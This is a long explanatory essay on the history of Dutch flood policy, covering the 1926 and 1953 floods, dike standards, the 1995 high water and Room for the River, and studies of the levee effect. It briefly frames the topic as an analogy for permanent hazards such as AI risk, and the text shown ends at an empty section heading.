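# From Flood Prevention to Living with Water: Dutch Flood Policy as a Model for Permanent Hazards, Including AI Risk

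## How did the Dutch keep floods out before the 1990s?

Dutch flood policy is the set of laws, taxes, safety standards and engineering works that protect the low-lying Netherlands from the North Sea, the large lakes and the rivers Rhine and Meuse. For most of the twentieth century it relied on strong dikes (earthen embankments, also called levees), dams and dunes. After high water on the rivers in 1993 and 1995, the government also began to give the rivers more room, and it later began to revise its plans on a fixed cycle.

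The flood hazard is permanent because rain will keep falling on the Rhine basin and storms will keep driving the sea against the coast. Every generation therefore has to decide again how much to spend on protection. Some people also ask how society should spend on protection from artificial intelligence, because they expect advanced systems to stay dangerous for as long as anyone can build them. Writers on the subject use the term "acute AI risk period" for the time when advanced AI could cause an irreversible global catastrophe, and they disagree about whether it can end.

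### Exposure, and who pays

Without flood defences about 55% of the country would regularly stand under water, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2025), a letter from the water minister to parliament. The national environmental assessment agency, PBL, in *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report*, splits that figure into 26% that lies below sea level and 29% that rivers can flood. PBL published the split because text it had supplied to the UN's climate panel wrongly put the whole 55% below sea level. The Delta Programme, in *Flood risk management*, uses a rounder 60%, and counts about nine million residents and some 70% of gross national product in the exposed area. (The Delta Programme is the national programme for flood safety and fresh water.)

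Most of the defences belong to the water boards, regional authorities with elected boards and the power to tax. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, manages a smaller share that includes the great dams and storm surge barriers, and central government writes the safety standards into law. The water boards pay for upkeep from their own taxes. According to *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (Expertise Network for Flood Protection, 2017), central government pays 50% of the cost of strengthening a major dike, all the water boards together pay 40%, and the board that manages the dike pays 10%. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat told parliament that in practice the last share has shrunk to almost nothing, because the subsidy is based on an advance estimate and nobody settles the difference afterwards.

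This pooling of costs is fairly recent. Water boards often began as private agreements among farmers who shared a threat (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017, *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*). In 1925, hundreds of separate boards and polder districts still built and maintained the dikes (a polder is low land enclosed by dikes, with its own drainage). Rijkswaterstaat could recommend how high and strong the dikes should be, but those who benefited had to pay for them, which in practice meant mostly the local landowners.

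### Spillways and the flood of 1926

Besides building dikes, the Dutch used spillways in several places, mostly in the east. A spillway, or *overlaat*, was a stretch of dike kept low on purpose so that a very high river would overflow there and spare the dikes downstream. The largest spillway system was the Beerse Overlaat on the Meuse, which flooded farmland in the province of Noord-Brabant almost every year, according to *Beerse Overlaat* (2016), a heritage record for the area.

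*De ramp die geen ramp mocht heten* ("The disaster that was not allowed to be called one") (Löffler, 2026) describes how the spillway on the Meuse worked. When the river at Grave reached about ten metres above the Dutch reference level, water ran over the low dike and two cannon in the town fired a warning, so that farmers for miles around could bring in their cattle. The water then flowed west across the fields as a temporary second river, usually about a metre deep, and rejoined the Meuse near 's-Hertogenbosch. Low guide dikes gave the villages some protection, some houses stood on mounds, and the land in between stayed free of buildings. The Rhine had spillways too. *The Spijkse Overlaat* (Exciting History) dates one of them to the eighteenth century and describes it flooding a polder again in the winter of 1941.

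Spillways protected some areas by flooding others, and people in the flooded areas complained. The Beerse Overlaat flooded Brabant so that dikes in the neighbouring province of Gelderland would hold. After years of argument, the state raised this spillway by half a metre in 1922. Brabant then flooded less often, but when the river was extremely high, more water stayed in the main channel and pressed on the dikes downstream.

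One of those dikes, at Overasselt, stood on sand, and people had known for years that it was weak. Rijkswaterstaat urged the polder district to raise it. The district repeatedly refused, saying its landowners could not afford the work, and asked the state and the province to contribute. In December 1925 the district learned that it would get no money. Overasselt's representative on the district board, who lived behind the dike, said that he still slept soundly there. The dike broke ten days later, on New Year's Eve.

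The water was up to four metres deep in places, and dozens of other dikes failed between Limburg in the south and the rivers IJssel and Vecht. At Lobith, where the Rhine enters the country, the flow reached 12,850 cubic metres a second, which the Expertise Network for Flood Protection still listed in 2017 as the highest ever measured there. Officially nobody died, though Löffler found local newspapers that reported one death during a rescue. The government declined to recognise a national disaster and so gave little help. It is hard to say how much the half-metre of 1922 contributed, since the dike at Overasselt was already poor. But the episode does show that the old system was weak because relief for one district raised the load on another, and because the people who had to pay for a dike could refuse.

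The Dutch government tried to contain the rivers. Rijkswaterstaat's *Living alongside rivers means living with water* (2026) describes how engineers straightened and canalised the Meuse, raised its dikes and closed its spillways. They closed one spillway, the Beerse Overlaat, in 1942 by raising the dike between Gassel and Linden. The best argument for this approach is that no major dike on the main rivers has failed since 1926.

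Dutch flood policy was also a choice between two old schools of thought. *Strijd om de rivieren* (Van Heezik, 2008), a history of two centuries of Dutch river policy, finds that the aim of a fully controlled, predictable river went almost unchallenged from about 1850 to 1965. Before then, engineers had quarrelled over it. A state commission observed in 1825 that some wanted higher and heavier dikes, others thought it physically and financially impossible to raise dikes generally, and a few wanted to lower them. Van Heezik calls the policy after 1996 a rebirth of the strategy of diverting water, so the approach that the Dutch government later named "living with water" was partly a return to an older one.

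### The 1953 flood and the Delta Works

The sea flood that shaped national policy came on 1 February 1953, when a severe storm coincided with a spring tide and broke the dikes of the southwest. It killed 1,836 people and forced some 70,000 from their homes. Bos and Zwaneveld put the material damage at 5% of national income and the flooded area at about 1,400 square kilometres, while the Expertise Network for Flood Protection puts the area at some 2,000. A skipper steered his ship into a dike in the most densely populated part of the country, and Bos and Zwaneveld credit him with keeping the water out of Rotterdam, Delft, Gouda and The Hague.

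Before the flood, Johan van Veen, a leading government engineer, had warned that the southwestern dikes were too low and in bad repair. His team had been drawing up plans to close the sea inlets since the 1930s, but war and reconstruction took priority. Seventeen days after the flood, the minister appointed the Deltacommissie, or Delta Commission. It advised closing several of the inlets with dams, which would shorten the coastline by about 700 kilometres and leave less dike exposed to the sea. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and the dams and barriers built under it are known as the Delta Works.

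The economist Jan Tinbergen compared the dams with the alternative of raising all the dikes. Raising the dikes had lower direct costs, at about €720 million against €820 million for the dams in 1954 prices. Once Tinbergen counted shorter journeys, less salt in the farmland and other side benefits, the net cost of the dams fell to about €515 million, against €700 million for the dikes. The dams' net cost was close to the €500 million of damage that the flood had done, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one similar disaster in the near future, though Tinbergen added that "nobody knows when the next floods will strike".

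The works cost about €5 billion instead of the €1 billion Tinbergen had estimated, chiefly because public protest led the government to replace the planned dam across the Eastern Scheldt with a barrier that closes only in storms. The change saved the tidal habitat and the fishery, though Tinbergen had not counted environmental damage in his estimates. The last part of the works, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, opened in 1997, forty-four years after the flood.

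### Putting a number on the danger

For centuries, engineers built each dike to withstand the highest water recorded at that spot, plus a margin. In 1939 the Dutch engineer Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hoek van Holland and found that their frequency formed a straight line on logarithmic paper. The line had no end point, so there was some chance that the sea would go over a dike of any height. There was also a fair chance that the existing record would be broken within a century.

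After 1953 this way of thinking became official, and planners still work with the quantities that follow from it. *Flood probability* is the chance per year that a protected area floods. Take a dike that holds at every water level up to its design level and fails at every level above it, and let the river exceed that level with a chance of 1 in 1,250 a year. The chance of staying dry in one year is 1,249 in 1,250. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of a flood at some point in fifty years is

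1 − (1,249/1,250)^50 ≈ 0.039,

or about 4%. Over eighty years, roughly a lifetime, it is about 6%. "Once in 1,250 years" sounds like a matter for remote descendants, but a family that stays put behind such a dike has a real chance of seeing it fail.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the defences are in place. Spending more cannot eliminate it, because a higher dike can still fail in a rarer flood. *Expected annual damage* measures this risk in money by multiplying the yearly probability of a flood by the damage it would do. If a flood behind the dike in this example would cost €5 billion (an invented figure) and has a 1-in-1,250 chance of happening each year, the expected damage is €4 million a year, which a planner can compare with the yearly cost of building higher. David van Dantzig, a mathematician who worked for the Delta Commission, used that comparison to derive a formula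 for the best dike height. The average does not distinguish between losing €5 billion in one night and losing €4 million every year for 1,250 years, though only the first would ruin a region.

### The old standards

The Delta Commission weighed the cost of stronger defences against the reduction in risk. It proposed the strictest standard for the west of the country, where a flood would do the most harm. Defences on the central coast had to withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Standards elsewhere were lower. The commission looked only at the coast, but later bodies applied its reasoning to the rivers, where 1 in 1,250 became the norm for the upper reaches.

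These figures referred to water levels, and the Expertise Network for Flood Protection distinguishes them from flood probabilities. A dike can fail below its design level if its slope slides or water seeps underneath, and a sturdy one may survive a level somewhat above it. Dutch law began expressing the standards as flood probabilities in 2017.

The required height of river dikes depended on the *design discharge*, the flow in cubic metres per second that the defences had to be able to carry. *Analyse van de maatgevende afvoer van de Rijn te Lobith* (Parmet, van de Langemheen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the method for the Rhine. Hydrologists took the peak flows measured at Lobith since 1901, fitted several statistical curves to them, used each curve to estimate the flow with a 1 in 1,250 chance of being reached in any year, and averaged the results. River models then converted that flow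 into a water level at each place along the banks, and the dike there had to be high enough for that level.

A record of about a hundred years is short for this purpose, so a few extreme peaks strongly affect the estimate. In 1993 a government commission calculated 14,500 cubic metres a second, then added 500 to allow for canal works upstream in Germany, for a total of 15,000. Parmet and colleagues repeated the calculation with measurements up to 1998. Before any correction for the German works, the estimate rose from 14,500 to 15,590, mainly because the record now included the high water of 1993 and 1995. The estimate could rise this way even if the river had not changed, and under the standard a higher estimate meant that dikes which had been high enough were now too low.

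The uncertainty was much larger than the adjustment. The 95% range around 15,590 ran from 12,730 to 18,570, and the choice of curve alone could move the estimate from 15,035 to 16,666. The official figure also went down as well as up. Van Heezik's chapter on flood protection since 1965 is titled, in translation, "From 18,000 to 15,000 to 18,000 or even more".

### Prevention and resilience

All the flood works the state built between 1926 and the 1990s were meant to keep the water out. This was *prevention*, which means lowering the chance of a flood or other catastrophe. *Resilience* means limiting the harm and speeding recovery once one happens, for instance with raised houses, evacuation plans or money for rebuilding.

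River widening is a form of flood prevention, although people often describe it as the opposite of dike building. A side channel, or a dike moved further inland, lets the same flow pass at a lower water level. The river then tops the dike less often, so floods are less likely. If the dike does break, the houses behind it are no better able to withstand the water than before.

The Beerse Overlaat had combined flood prevention with living with water. It helped prevent floods in Gelderland by taking pressure off the dikes there, but it sent the water into Brabant. People in Brabant lived with the floods by using mounds, guide dikes and a warning cannon shot, and by not building on the fields. After 1942 they no longer needed these measures, and between 1950 and 1980 the first farmhouses went up on the old path of the flood.

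## What made Dutch policy turn away from ever-higher dikes?

For nearly seventy years after the flood of 1926, the Rhine stayed well below its peak that year. Its flow at Lobith never rose above 10,300 cubic metres a second, according to measurements collected by Parmet and colleagues. It then reached 11,100 in December 1993 and 12,060 in the winter of 1995, when the dikes came close to breaking.

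Within a few years the government was planning to widen the rivers. Rijkswaterstaat's *Thirty years later* (2025) gives the two high waters as the direct reason for Room for the River, the programme that did most of the widening. But the government first responded in 1995 by building dikes faster, and the idea of widening the rivers was older than the floods.

### Two high waters and an evacuation

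The Meuse did most of the damage in 1993. It peaked at 3,120 cubic metres a second in December and flooded large areas of Limburg, the southernmost province, where the river runs mostly through a natural valley. Villages such as Itteren and Borgharen had no dikes and were flooded. In January 1995 the Meuse rose again, to a lower peak of 2,870 cubic metres a second, but the high water lasted longer and did more harm further downstream.

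The greater danger on the branches of the Rhine, where dikes protect low polders, came in 1995, when meltwater from the Alps coincided with long rains in the Ardennes, northern France and Germany. *Metamorphosis of a Waterway* (Rădulescu, Leendertse and Arts, 2021) also lists frozen soil in the uplands as a cause, and describes how the dikes near Nijmegen began to show signs of instability.

On a dike east of Nijmegen, a reporter for The Independent heard a sucking sound each time waves hit the clay. Further down the Waal, at Ochten, hundreds of soldiers reinforced the dike with sandbags, according to Utrecht University's *Ready for the rising water*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experience Pays Off For Flooded Europe* estimated that many towns could have been under about five metres of water if the dikes had burst.

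According to Voxweb's *‘1995’* (2020), Jan Terlouw, who headed the province of Gelderland as Queen's Commissioner, decided to evacuate on 31 January after much hesitation and long consultation with mayors and dike wardens. The water at Lobith then stood 16.63 metres above the Dutch reference level. More than 250,000 people and a million animals left the area. A few days later the water fell without any main river dike having broken, and the residents went home.

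The river was not exceptionally high by the official standard, which required the dikes to withstand a flow with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250. Parmet and colleagues later estimated that the Rhine reaches 11,570 cubic metres a second once in 50 years on average and 12,470 once in 100 years, and the 1995 peak lies between the two. The dikes had therefore nearly failed under a flow more than ten times as likely as the one they were supposed to withstand. An engineer could draw the conventional lesson from Ochten that the Dutch should finally build the dikes they had decided on decades earlier.

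### Why the dikes were not ready

In 1958 the government decided to strengthen the Rhine dikes to a standard of 1 in 3,000 a year, according to *Policy analysis of river-dike improvement in the Netherlands* (Breusers and Vis, 1994). The Delta Works and the sea dikes took most of the money, so the water boards made little progress on the rivers until the 1970s, when they met strong opposition. A higher dike needs a wider base, and the works destroyed old houses along the dikes and damaged a landscape that many people loved. Engineers also drew up the designs among themselves and showed them to residents too late for objections to make much difference.

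In 1977 a government commission tried to settle the dispute by lowering the standard to 1 in 1,250, with a design discharge of 16,500 cubic metres a second, and asking for gentler designs and more consultation. This had little effect. In July 1992 the protests led the minister to appoint another commission, the Boertien Commission, and to order a five-month study from Delft Hydraulics, a Dutch research institute, and the American RAND Corporation. Of the 570 kilometres of dike in the study area, 370 still needed work.

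An analysis of whether the country could save the landscape by accepting more flood risk found that it mostly could not. Even under a standard of 1 in 200, the water boards would have to strengthen 270 kilometres of dikes, because many that were high enough were too weak. The share of natural, cultural and landscape features that survived would rise only from 75% to 84%, while the present value of expected flood damage would rise from 1.4 billion guilders to 7.6 billion.

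Better design achieved more, because steel sheet piles and similar structures could keep a dike narrow. This would preserve 89% of the features and cost about 1.06 billion guilders, compared with 780 million for ordinary practice. The commission chose this option and kept the standard of 1 in 1,250. It also lowered the design discharge to 15,000 after a new analysis of the river's record.

The analysts also assessed ways of widening the river, including overflow sections, storage basins, a deeper river bed, a lower flood plain, and side channels of the kind the World Wildlife Fund had proposed. They concluded that none of these measures, alone or combined, could replace dike strengthening, but they thought digging out the flood plain could relieve local bottlenecks and offset possible effects of climate change.

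Environmentalists had been working on such ideas for some years. Kaufmann and Wiering (2021), in *The role of discourses in understanding institutional stability and change*, studied four decades of Dutch policy documents and interviewed 40 people from government, industry and interest groups. They point to Plan Ooievaar ("Plan Stork") of 1986 and a 1992 plan called Living Rivers, both of which combined river management with nature restoration. Conservation organisations widened rivers in pilot projects, and the water authorities, once dominated by civil engineers, hired biologists. Even so, Kaufmann and Wiering describe about 25 years of stalemate over the river dikes, in which protesters could delay the works but could not get the government to adopt a different policy.

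### Dikes first, wider rivers later

The high water ended the stalemate in favour of the dikes. On 13 February 1995, two weeks after the evacuation, the government presented an accelerated programme of dike works, and both houses of parliament passed the necessary law within weeks. Utrecht University's account describes it as an emergency law, though nobody was allowed to call it that. The act shortened procedures and suspended environmental impact assessment, which the analysts for the Boertien Commission had recommended making compulsory. The water boards had to finish the most urgent dikes in 1995 and 1996, and the rest before 2001.

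Many people blamed the danger on delays in finishing the dikes. *Hoog water langs de grote rivieren*, a 1995 editorial, attributes the delays to shifting political priorities and slow procedures. Kaufmann and Wiering add that the water engineers were best placed to act fast because they had expertise, money and long-standing access to decision-makers. The engineers went back to the old language of a fight against water.

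The protests still influenced how the work was done. In the late 1990s, the environmental news service edie reported that builders were using sheet piles and removable flood walls to avoid demolishing houses along about 600 kilometres of dike.

In December 1994 a second commission advised the government to deepen the bed of the Meuse, restore some nature, and build embankments only where other measures fell short. The river flooded again a few weeks later. Under public pressure the government started with the embankments there too, and finished them in 1996 and 1997.

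River widening followed slowly. In 1996 the government adopted a policy restricting new building in the flood plains. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first widening works on the Meuse to 1997 and the Room for the River programme on the Rhine branches to 2002. The government settled the full package of measures for the Rhine in 2005, and construction began in 2007, twelve years after the evacuation.

### How the floods raised the standard

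While the water boards were bringing the dikes up to the standard, the two new peaks led hydrologists to raise their estimate of the 1-in-1,250 flow, which the dikes had to withstand. As early as February 1995, Delft Hydraulics estimated this flow at about 1,000 cubic metres a second more than the Boertien Commission had.

For the official revision of 2001, Parmet and colleagues made four estimates of the design discharge, ranging from 15,590 to 16,070. For all but the lowest, they added further curves or adjusted the older measurements for the German canal works. They declined to call any of the estimates the best. The government then raised the official design discharge from 15,000 to 16,000.

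That is an increase of only 7%, but at this end of the curve a small change in flow means a large change in probability. Interpolating in the highest of the four calculations gives a flow of 15,000 a chance of about 1 in 550 a year. The official chance that the river would exceed the design level of an existing dike built for 15,000 had therefore more than doubled.

The extra flow also had to fit between the dikes. According to Delft Hydraulics' *Onderzoek naar effectiviteit van noodoverloopgebieden* (2001), at a flow of 16,000 cubic metres per second the water would rise about 30 centimetres above the design level on the Waal and the IJssel, and about 20 centimetres above it on the Neder-Rijn and Lek. At 18,000, the Waal would rise about 90 centimetres above the design level.

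For Ralph Schielen, who advises Rijkswaterstaat on water management, the main problem with ever-higher dikes is that the higher a dike is, the worse the consequences when it fails. He says that if the agency had followed its own method strictly, it would have had to raise all the dikes again after 1995, and "you can't keep doing that indefinitely".

"All the dikes" is probably too broad. Until 1993 engineers had designed for 16,500 cubic metres per second, more than the new figure, so the dikes they had already strengthened should have had some height to spare. The Dutch could also have managed one more raising of 30 centimetres, since the water boards were strengthening hundreds of kilometres of dike in about five years. Schielen's argument is stronger when applied to all the raisings that might follow.

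The best estimate available to Parmet and colleagues was that climate change would increase extreme flows on the Rhine by 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, from 16,000 cubic metres per second to 16,800 and then 17,600. *Implementing policy innovations* (van den Brink and Meijerink, 2005) reports that the ministry aimed higher still, planning to accommodate 18,000 by the middle of the century. Regional and local governments called this figure unrealistic, arguing that such a large flow would first cause immense floods in Germany, which would lower the water in the Netherlands.

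Old records also gave engineers reason to distrust any fixed figure. Parmet and colleagues compared modern measurements with reports of high water at Cologne going back to the year 800. Over the whole period, the Rhine exceeded 9,000 cubic metres a second about once in 24 years, while the measurements since 1901 imply once in 11 years. Earlier writers may have missed some floods, and river works probably explain a good part of the difference. Still, the whole method relied on twentieth-century measurements, which were a poor sample of the river's longer history.

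### Shock, old ideas, or a standard that would not stay still

The shock of the near-disaster is the simplest explanation for the new policy, but on its own it is a weak explanation for wider rivers. Van den Brink and Meijerink write that the floods made river experts aware of the limits of relying on higher dikes alone, and one of the theories they test holds that institutions change radically only after a crisis or an outside shock. The shock does explain the timing, because parliament did within weeks what successive governments had failed to do for 25 years. But parliament responded by speeding up work on the dikes, and the floods of 1926 and 1953 had also led to more dikes and dams.

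If the water boards had finished their work by 1990, the flow of 1995 would have passed well below the design level and nobody would have had to leave home. The two peaks would still have entered the statistics and raised the design discharge. Engineers would then have faced the problem that Schielen describes, but with far less public attention and probably less money.

Kaufmann and Wiering put more weight on ideas that already existed but needed an opportunity. They argue that the pilot projects and the biologists inside the water authorities allowed engineers and environmentalists to compromise after the floods. Schielen says something similar about the Meuse, where the high water sped up several existing plans. This explains the form of the new policy well. Officials could choose side channels and set-back dikes because other people had already designed them and tried some of them out.

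But the government's analysts had rejected these ideas in 1993, and the government had passed them over in February 1995. They seem to have become useful only when the problem changed. In 1993 the analysts had considered whether widening the rivers could replace strengthening 370 kilometres of weak dike, and it could not. After 1995 the water boards strengthened those dikes anyway, which left the problem of carrying another 1,000 cubic metres a second. Widening could do that, and the analysts had already suggested a similar use for it when they wrote about climate change. River widening therefore entered Dutch policy as an addition to the dikes, and like them it was meant to lower the chance of a flood.

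Another explanation is that the Dutch came to accept the hazard as permanent, but this can only be right if it means that they came to doubt the work on the dikes would ever end. Nobody had supposed that the Rhine would stop rising, and Wemelsfelder had shown in 1939 that no dike could be high enough to rule out a flood. People could still believe, however, that the government would set a standard, the water boards would build to it, and only maintenance would remain. The new design discharge made this hard to believe, because the target moved while the boards were still working towards the old one.

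Of the three explanations, this narrower version fits the order of events best. It explains why the widening came later than the emergency law, and why the Dutch did both. The evidence about what officials believed is thinner. Schielen gave his account in 2026, and hindsight may have simplified it. The article in edie is better evidence because it dates from the late 1990s and draws on work at Delft Hydraulics. It contains the same idea, that "however high the dikes are, there still is a limit" to the safety they can guarantee. It also mentions that the public would hardly accept higher dikes, so the engineers had a political as well as a technical reason to look for alternatives.

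The Flood Defence Act of 1996 is further evidence of this. It fixed the dike standards in law, but it also required the government to publish new figures for river flows and water levels every five years and to have the dikes checked regularly against the standards. Kaufmann and Wiering report that around 30% of the main defences failed to meet the standards. The government had first sent the bill to parliament in 1989, so even before the rivers rose, some officials may have doubted that the work would ever be finished.

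## Do higher dikes make the next flood more damaging?

Ralph Schielen of Rijkswaterstaat objected to ever-higher dikes because a higher dike does more harm when it fails. This could happen for two reasons. A higher dike can hold back deeper water, so a breach floods the land faster. People may also build more behind a dike they trust and prepare less for a flood, which researchers call the *levee effect*. The physics is fairly certain, but the levee effect depends on how people behave, and the evidence that it increases building is much better than the evidence that it increases deaths or damage.

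### Deeper water

Suppose a water board raises a dike from four metres to five. The extra height makes no difference in a three-metre flood, but in a flood of four and a half metres the old dike would have overflowed and probably broken, while the new one may hold. If the new dike breaks too, more water will be standing against it than when the old one would have broken. The flow through each metre of a gap's width grows roughly with the water depth to the power 1.5, so doubling the depth sends about 2.8 times as much water into the polder every second. Residents then have less time to leave, and if the river stays high they also face deeper water. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) point out in *Levees* that when a flood tops a levee, losses can be greater than if there had been no levee.

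Dikes can also raise river levels by cutting the river off from land where high water would otherwise spread out. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa, which found that levees had raised high water considerably. Some of that water ends up on neighbouring land. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied house sales around levees completed since 1990 by the US Army Corps of Engineers, the main federal builder of flood defences. Prices rose by 2.8% behind the levees and fell by as much as 1.1% in unprotected areas nearby. In total, protected homes gained $862 million in value and those nearby lost $631 million. The Dutch had faced the same problem with the Beerse Overlaat.

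### Gilbert White's thesis

Researchers usually trace the levee effect to Gilbert White, an American geographer who reviewed flood-control proposals for the federal government in the 1930s. Almost all of the proposals relied on dams, levees and channel works. White finished his doctoral thesis, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, in 1942 and published it in 1945. Kates (2011), in *Gilbert F. White*, quotes its best-known line: "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." White meant that losses were high because people had built on flood plains.

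The thesis listed eight ways of adjusting to floods. People could raise the land, manage land upstream to reduce the flow, or build levees and reservoirs. They could also take emergency measures, make buildings less vulnerable, keep the flood plain for uses that suffer little damage, pay relief to victims, or buy insurance. In this field, most of the last five are now called resilience. White wanted governments to compare all eight. He told an interviewer for the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White* that the thesis's most significant idea was to consider the whole range of alternatives.

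White was therefore less hostile to levees than the thesis's reputation suggests. On the opening page, he even uses New Orleans as an example of wise adjustment, with the city doing business behind its levee while the river stood high above the streets. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the city became the standard example of the levee effect.

A study that White led in the 1950s comes closer to the modern argument. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* reports its finding that average yearly flood losses had kept rising although the United States had spent $4 billion on flood protection since 1936. Developers moved onto flood plains after defences were announced but before work on them began, and the study called the Army Corps, "against its inclinations", one of the country's major property developers. Rising losses alone do not show that protection was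 to blame, because a growing economy would have had more to lose anyway.

### A model of floods and memory

Di Baldassarre and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical model of an imaginary town, WetTown, on a river that sometimes rises very high. The model tracks the size of the town, its distance from the river, the height of its levee and its residents' awareness of floods.

1. The town grows faster the closer it is to the river, because the river carries its trade.
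2. High water tops the levee and destroys part of the town. The share destroyed is larger when the water is higher and the town is closer.
3. The flood makes people aware of the danger. If the damage exceeds the cost of a higher levee and the town can afford one, it raises the levee to slightly above the level the water has just reached.
4. The new levee makes people feel safer, which halves the shock of the flood. Awareness then fades, falling by half about every 15 years.
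5. As people forget, the town moves back towards the river and grows.
6. The levee keeps out the smaller floods that would have reminded people of the danger. When a flood does top it, the town is closer to the water and loses a larger share of its property.

The formula for the share destroyed, *F*, is

F = 1 − exp(−(W + 0.5H) / 0.01D),

where *W* is the high water without a levee, *H* is the height of the levee and *D* is the town's distance from the river, all in metres. The formula applies only when the water, W + 0.5H, is higher than the levee. With no levee and a high water of six metres, a town 2,000 metres from the river loses 26% of its property. A town 1,000 metres away loses 45%.

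The researchers simulated 2,000 years with cheap, moderately priced and very expensive levees. When levees were too expensive for the town, every high water flooded it, but the damage was moderate. With cheap levees, the town had few floods, but some were catastrophic. At the middle price, the town could not afford a levee for about 700 years. Once it could, it moved closer to the river.

The term 0.5H strongly affects these results. It adds half a metre to the high water for every metre of levee, so a ten-metre levee cannot hold any flood that would have passed five metres without it. Some of the damage in the simulation comes from this severe assumption rather than from forgetfulness.

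Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an "educated hypothesis" and do not offer it as a prediction for any particular place. Their real example is Occhiobello, a town on the Po in Italy, where the population grew as the levees rose. The population fell sharply after the levee failed in 1951. The town then got higher levees and began to grow again. On memory, they cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas. Of these, 90% named experience of a flood as the main source of their awareness, and only 5% mentioned official information.

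### How much growth would cancel the protection?

A hypothetical polder has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do €1 billion of damage, so the expected annual damage is €10 million. The water board raises the dike, which cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 1,000. Over the next century, people build so much in the polder that a flood would do €12 billion of damage, twelve times as much as before. The expected annual damage is now €12 million, higher than before the dike was raised, even though a flood is a tenth as likely.

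The polder would probably have grown without the dike, so it would be wrong to conclude that the dike made things worse. If the damage at stake had still grown by 2.1% a year, it would have reached about €8 billion after a century.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage in a flood | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dike, at the start | 1 in 100 | €1 billion | €10 million |
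| Old dike, a century later | 1 in 100 | €8 billion | €80 million |
| Higher dike, a century later | 1 in 1,000 | €12 billion | €12 million |

In this version, the levee effect makes the damage at stake €12 billion instead of €8 billion. This adds €4 million to the expected annual damage, while the lower probability of flooding reduces it by €72 million. The levee effect would cancel the protection completely only if the higher dike made the damage at stake ten times what it would otherwise have been.

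Researchers therefore need to know how much more people build behind a dike than they would have built without it. A rise in building after the dike went up doesn't show this, because some of that building might have happened anyway.

### Building behind American levees

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, used records of thousands of American levees and about 70 years of annual land-use data. They compared urban growth on each protected flood plain with growth in the surrounding county, before and after the levee was finished. After construction, growth sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, especially in the central and western states.

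In some counties, however, urban growth slowed after the levee was built. Ding and colleagues interpret the overall result as a change in how people saw the flood plain, but land-use data cannot show what people thought. Drier land is also more useful, so a developer who fully understood the remaining risk might still have built there.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compares the change in housebuilding where new levees were built with the change in areas without levee protection. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time. If this made potential damage 50% higher, as in the example of €12 billion instead of €8 billion, it would offset only a small part of a tenfold cut in flood probability.

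The levee effect also includes weaker preparation, which building rates cannot measure. Vinnakota and Ziff measured preparation by flood insurance, with a main sample of 165 levees. The number of households with insurance fell by 20% after construction. Insurance prices and the legal duty to buy cover usually change only later, if the government accredits the levee. Accreditation made no further difference, so people seem to have reacted to the levee itself. Some may have been complacent, but buying less insurance is also a reasonable response to a lower risk. Either way, fewer households would have money to rebuild if the levee failed.

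### Two banks of a river in Bangladesh

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows a more direct comparison, because its west bank has had an embankment since the 1960s and its east bank has not. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared two rural areas, one protected and one unprotected, and two towns, one with stronger defences than the other. Population density rose faster where protection was better. In another pair of districts, density rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected bank and by 10 on the unprotected one.

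In 2017 the river rose to a record level and flooded both banks, covering 59% of the protected land and 55% of the unprotected land. In the countryside, three people per 100,000 died in the protected area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected area. In the towns, two per 100,000 died behind the stronger defences and one per 100,000 behind the weaker ones.

This is one of the few cases where researchers could compare deaths in the same flood under different levels of protection. But the four areas had fewer than half a million residents in total, so the death rates reflect only about nine deaths, and a single accident, such as a capsized boat, could have changed the result. Ferdous and colleagues also warn that the areas differed in literacy and that people were spread unevenly within them. The protected areas had less damage in ordinary years and more economic growth.

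### The newest studies

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025. About 70% reported conclusive evidence of the levee effect, meaning that protection had encouraged building, reduced preparation or increased the damage in rare floods. Only 5% found that the effect was absent or that something had reduced it. However, 43% of the studies measured only the people or property in the flood zone, and the reviewers argue that growth in these cannot confirm the effect by itself. Researchers may also favor places where they expect to find it.

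In *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared development on flood plains worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Economic output per square kilometre grew 4.5 times as fast in regions protected against a 1-in-100-year flood or rarer as in regions with protection below the 1-in-10-year level. They attribute this to the levee effect, but the cause is hard to isolate because rich and fast-growing regions can also afford better dikes, and governments have more reason to build them there.

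*New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. Levees greatly reduced the flood hazard where they stood and increased it on unprotected stretches. Over four decades, urban areas grew faster behind levees than elsewhere. Rapid population growth has largely offset the protection, so about as many people are exposed to floods today, with levees, as in earlier decades without them. Since the population would have grown anyway, this resembles the example in which expected damage stays roughly level but would have been far higher with the old dike.

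People also build on flood plains that have no dikes. *Urban Expansion and Protection Gaps amid Evolving Flood Exposure* (Rentschler, Klaiber and colleagues, 2026) mapped more than 11,000 German municipalities from 2016 to 2025. In several regions, settlements grew faster in flood zones than in safe ones, although many of the most exposed areas had no engineered defences.

### Growth as a benefit

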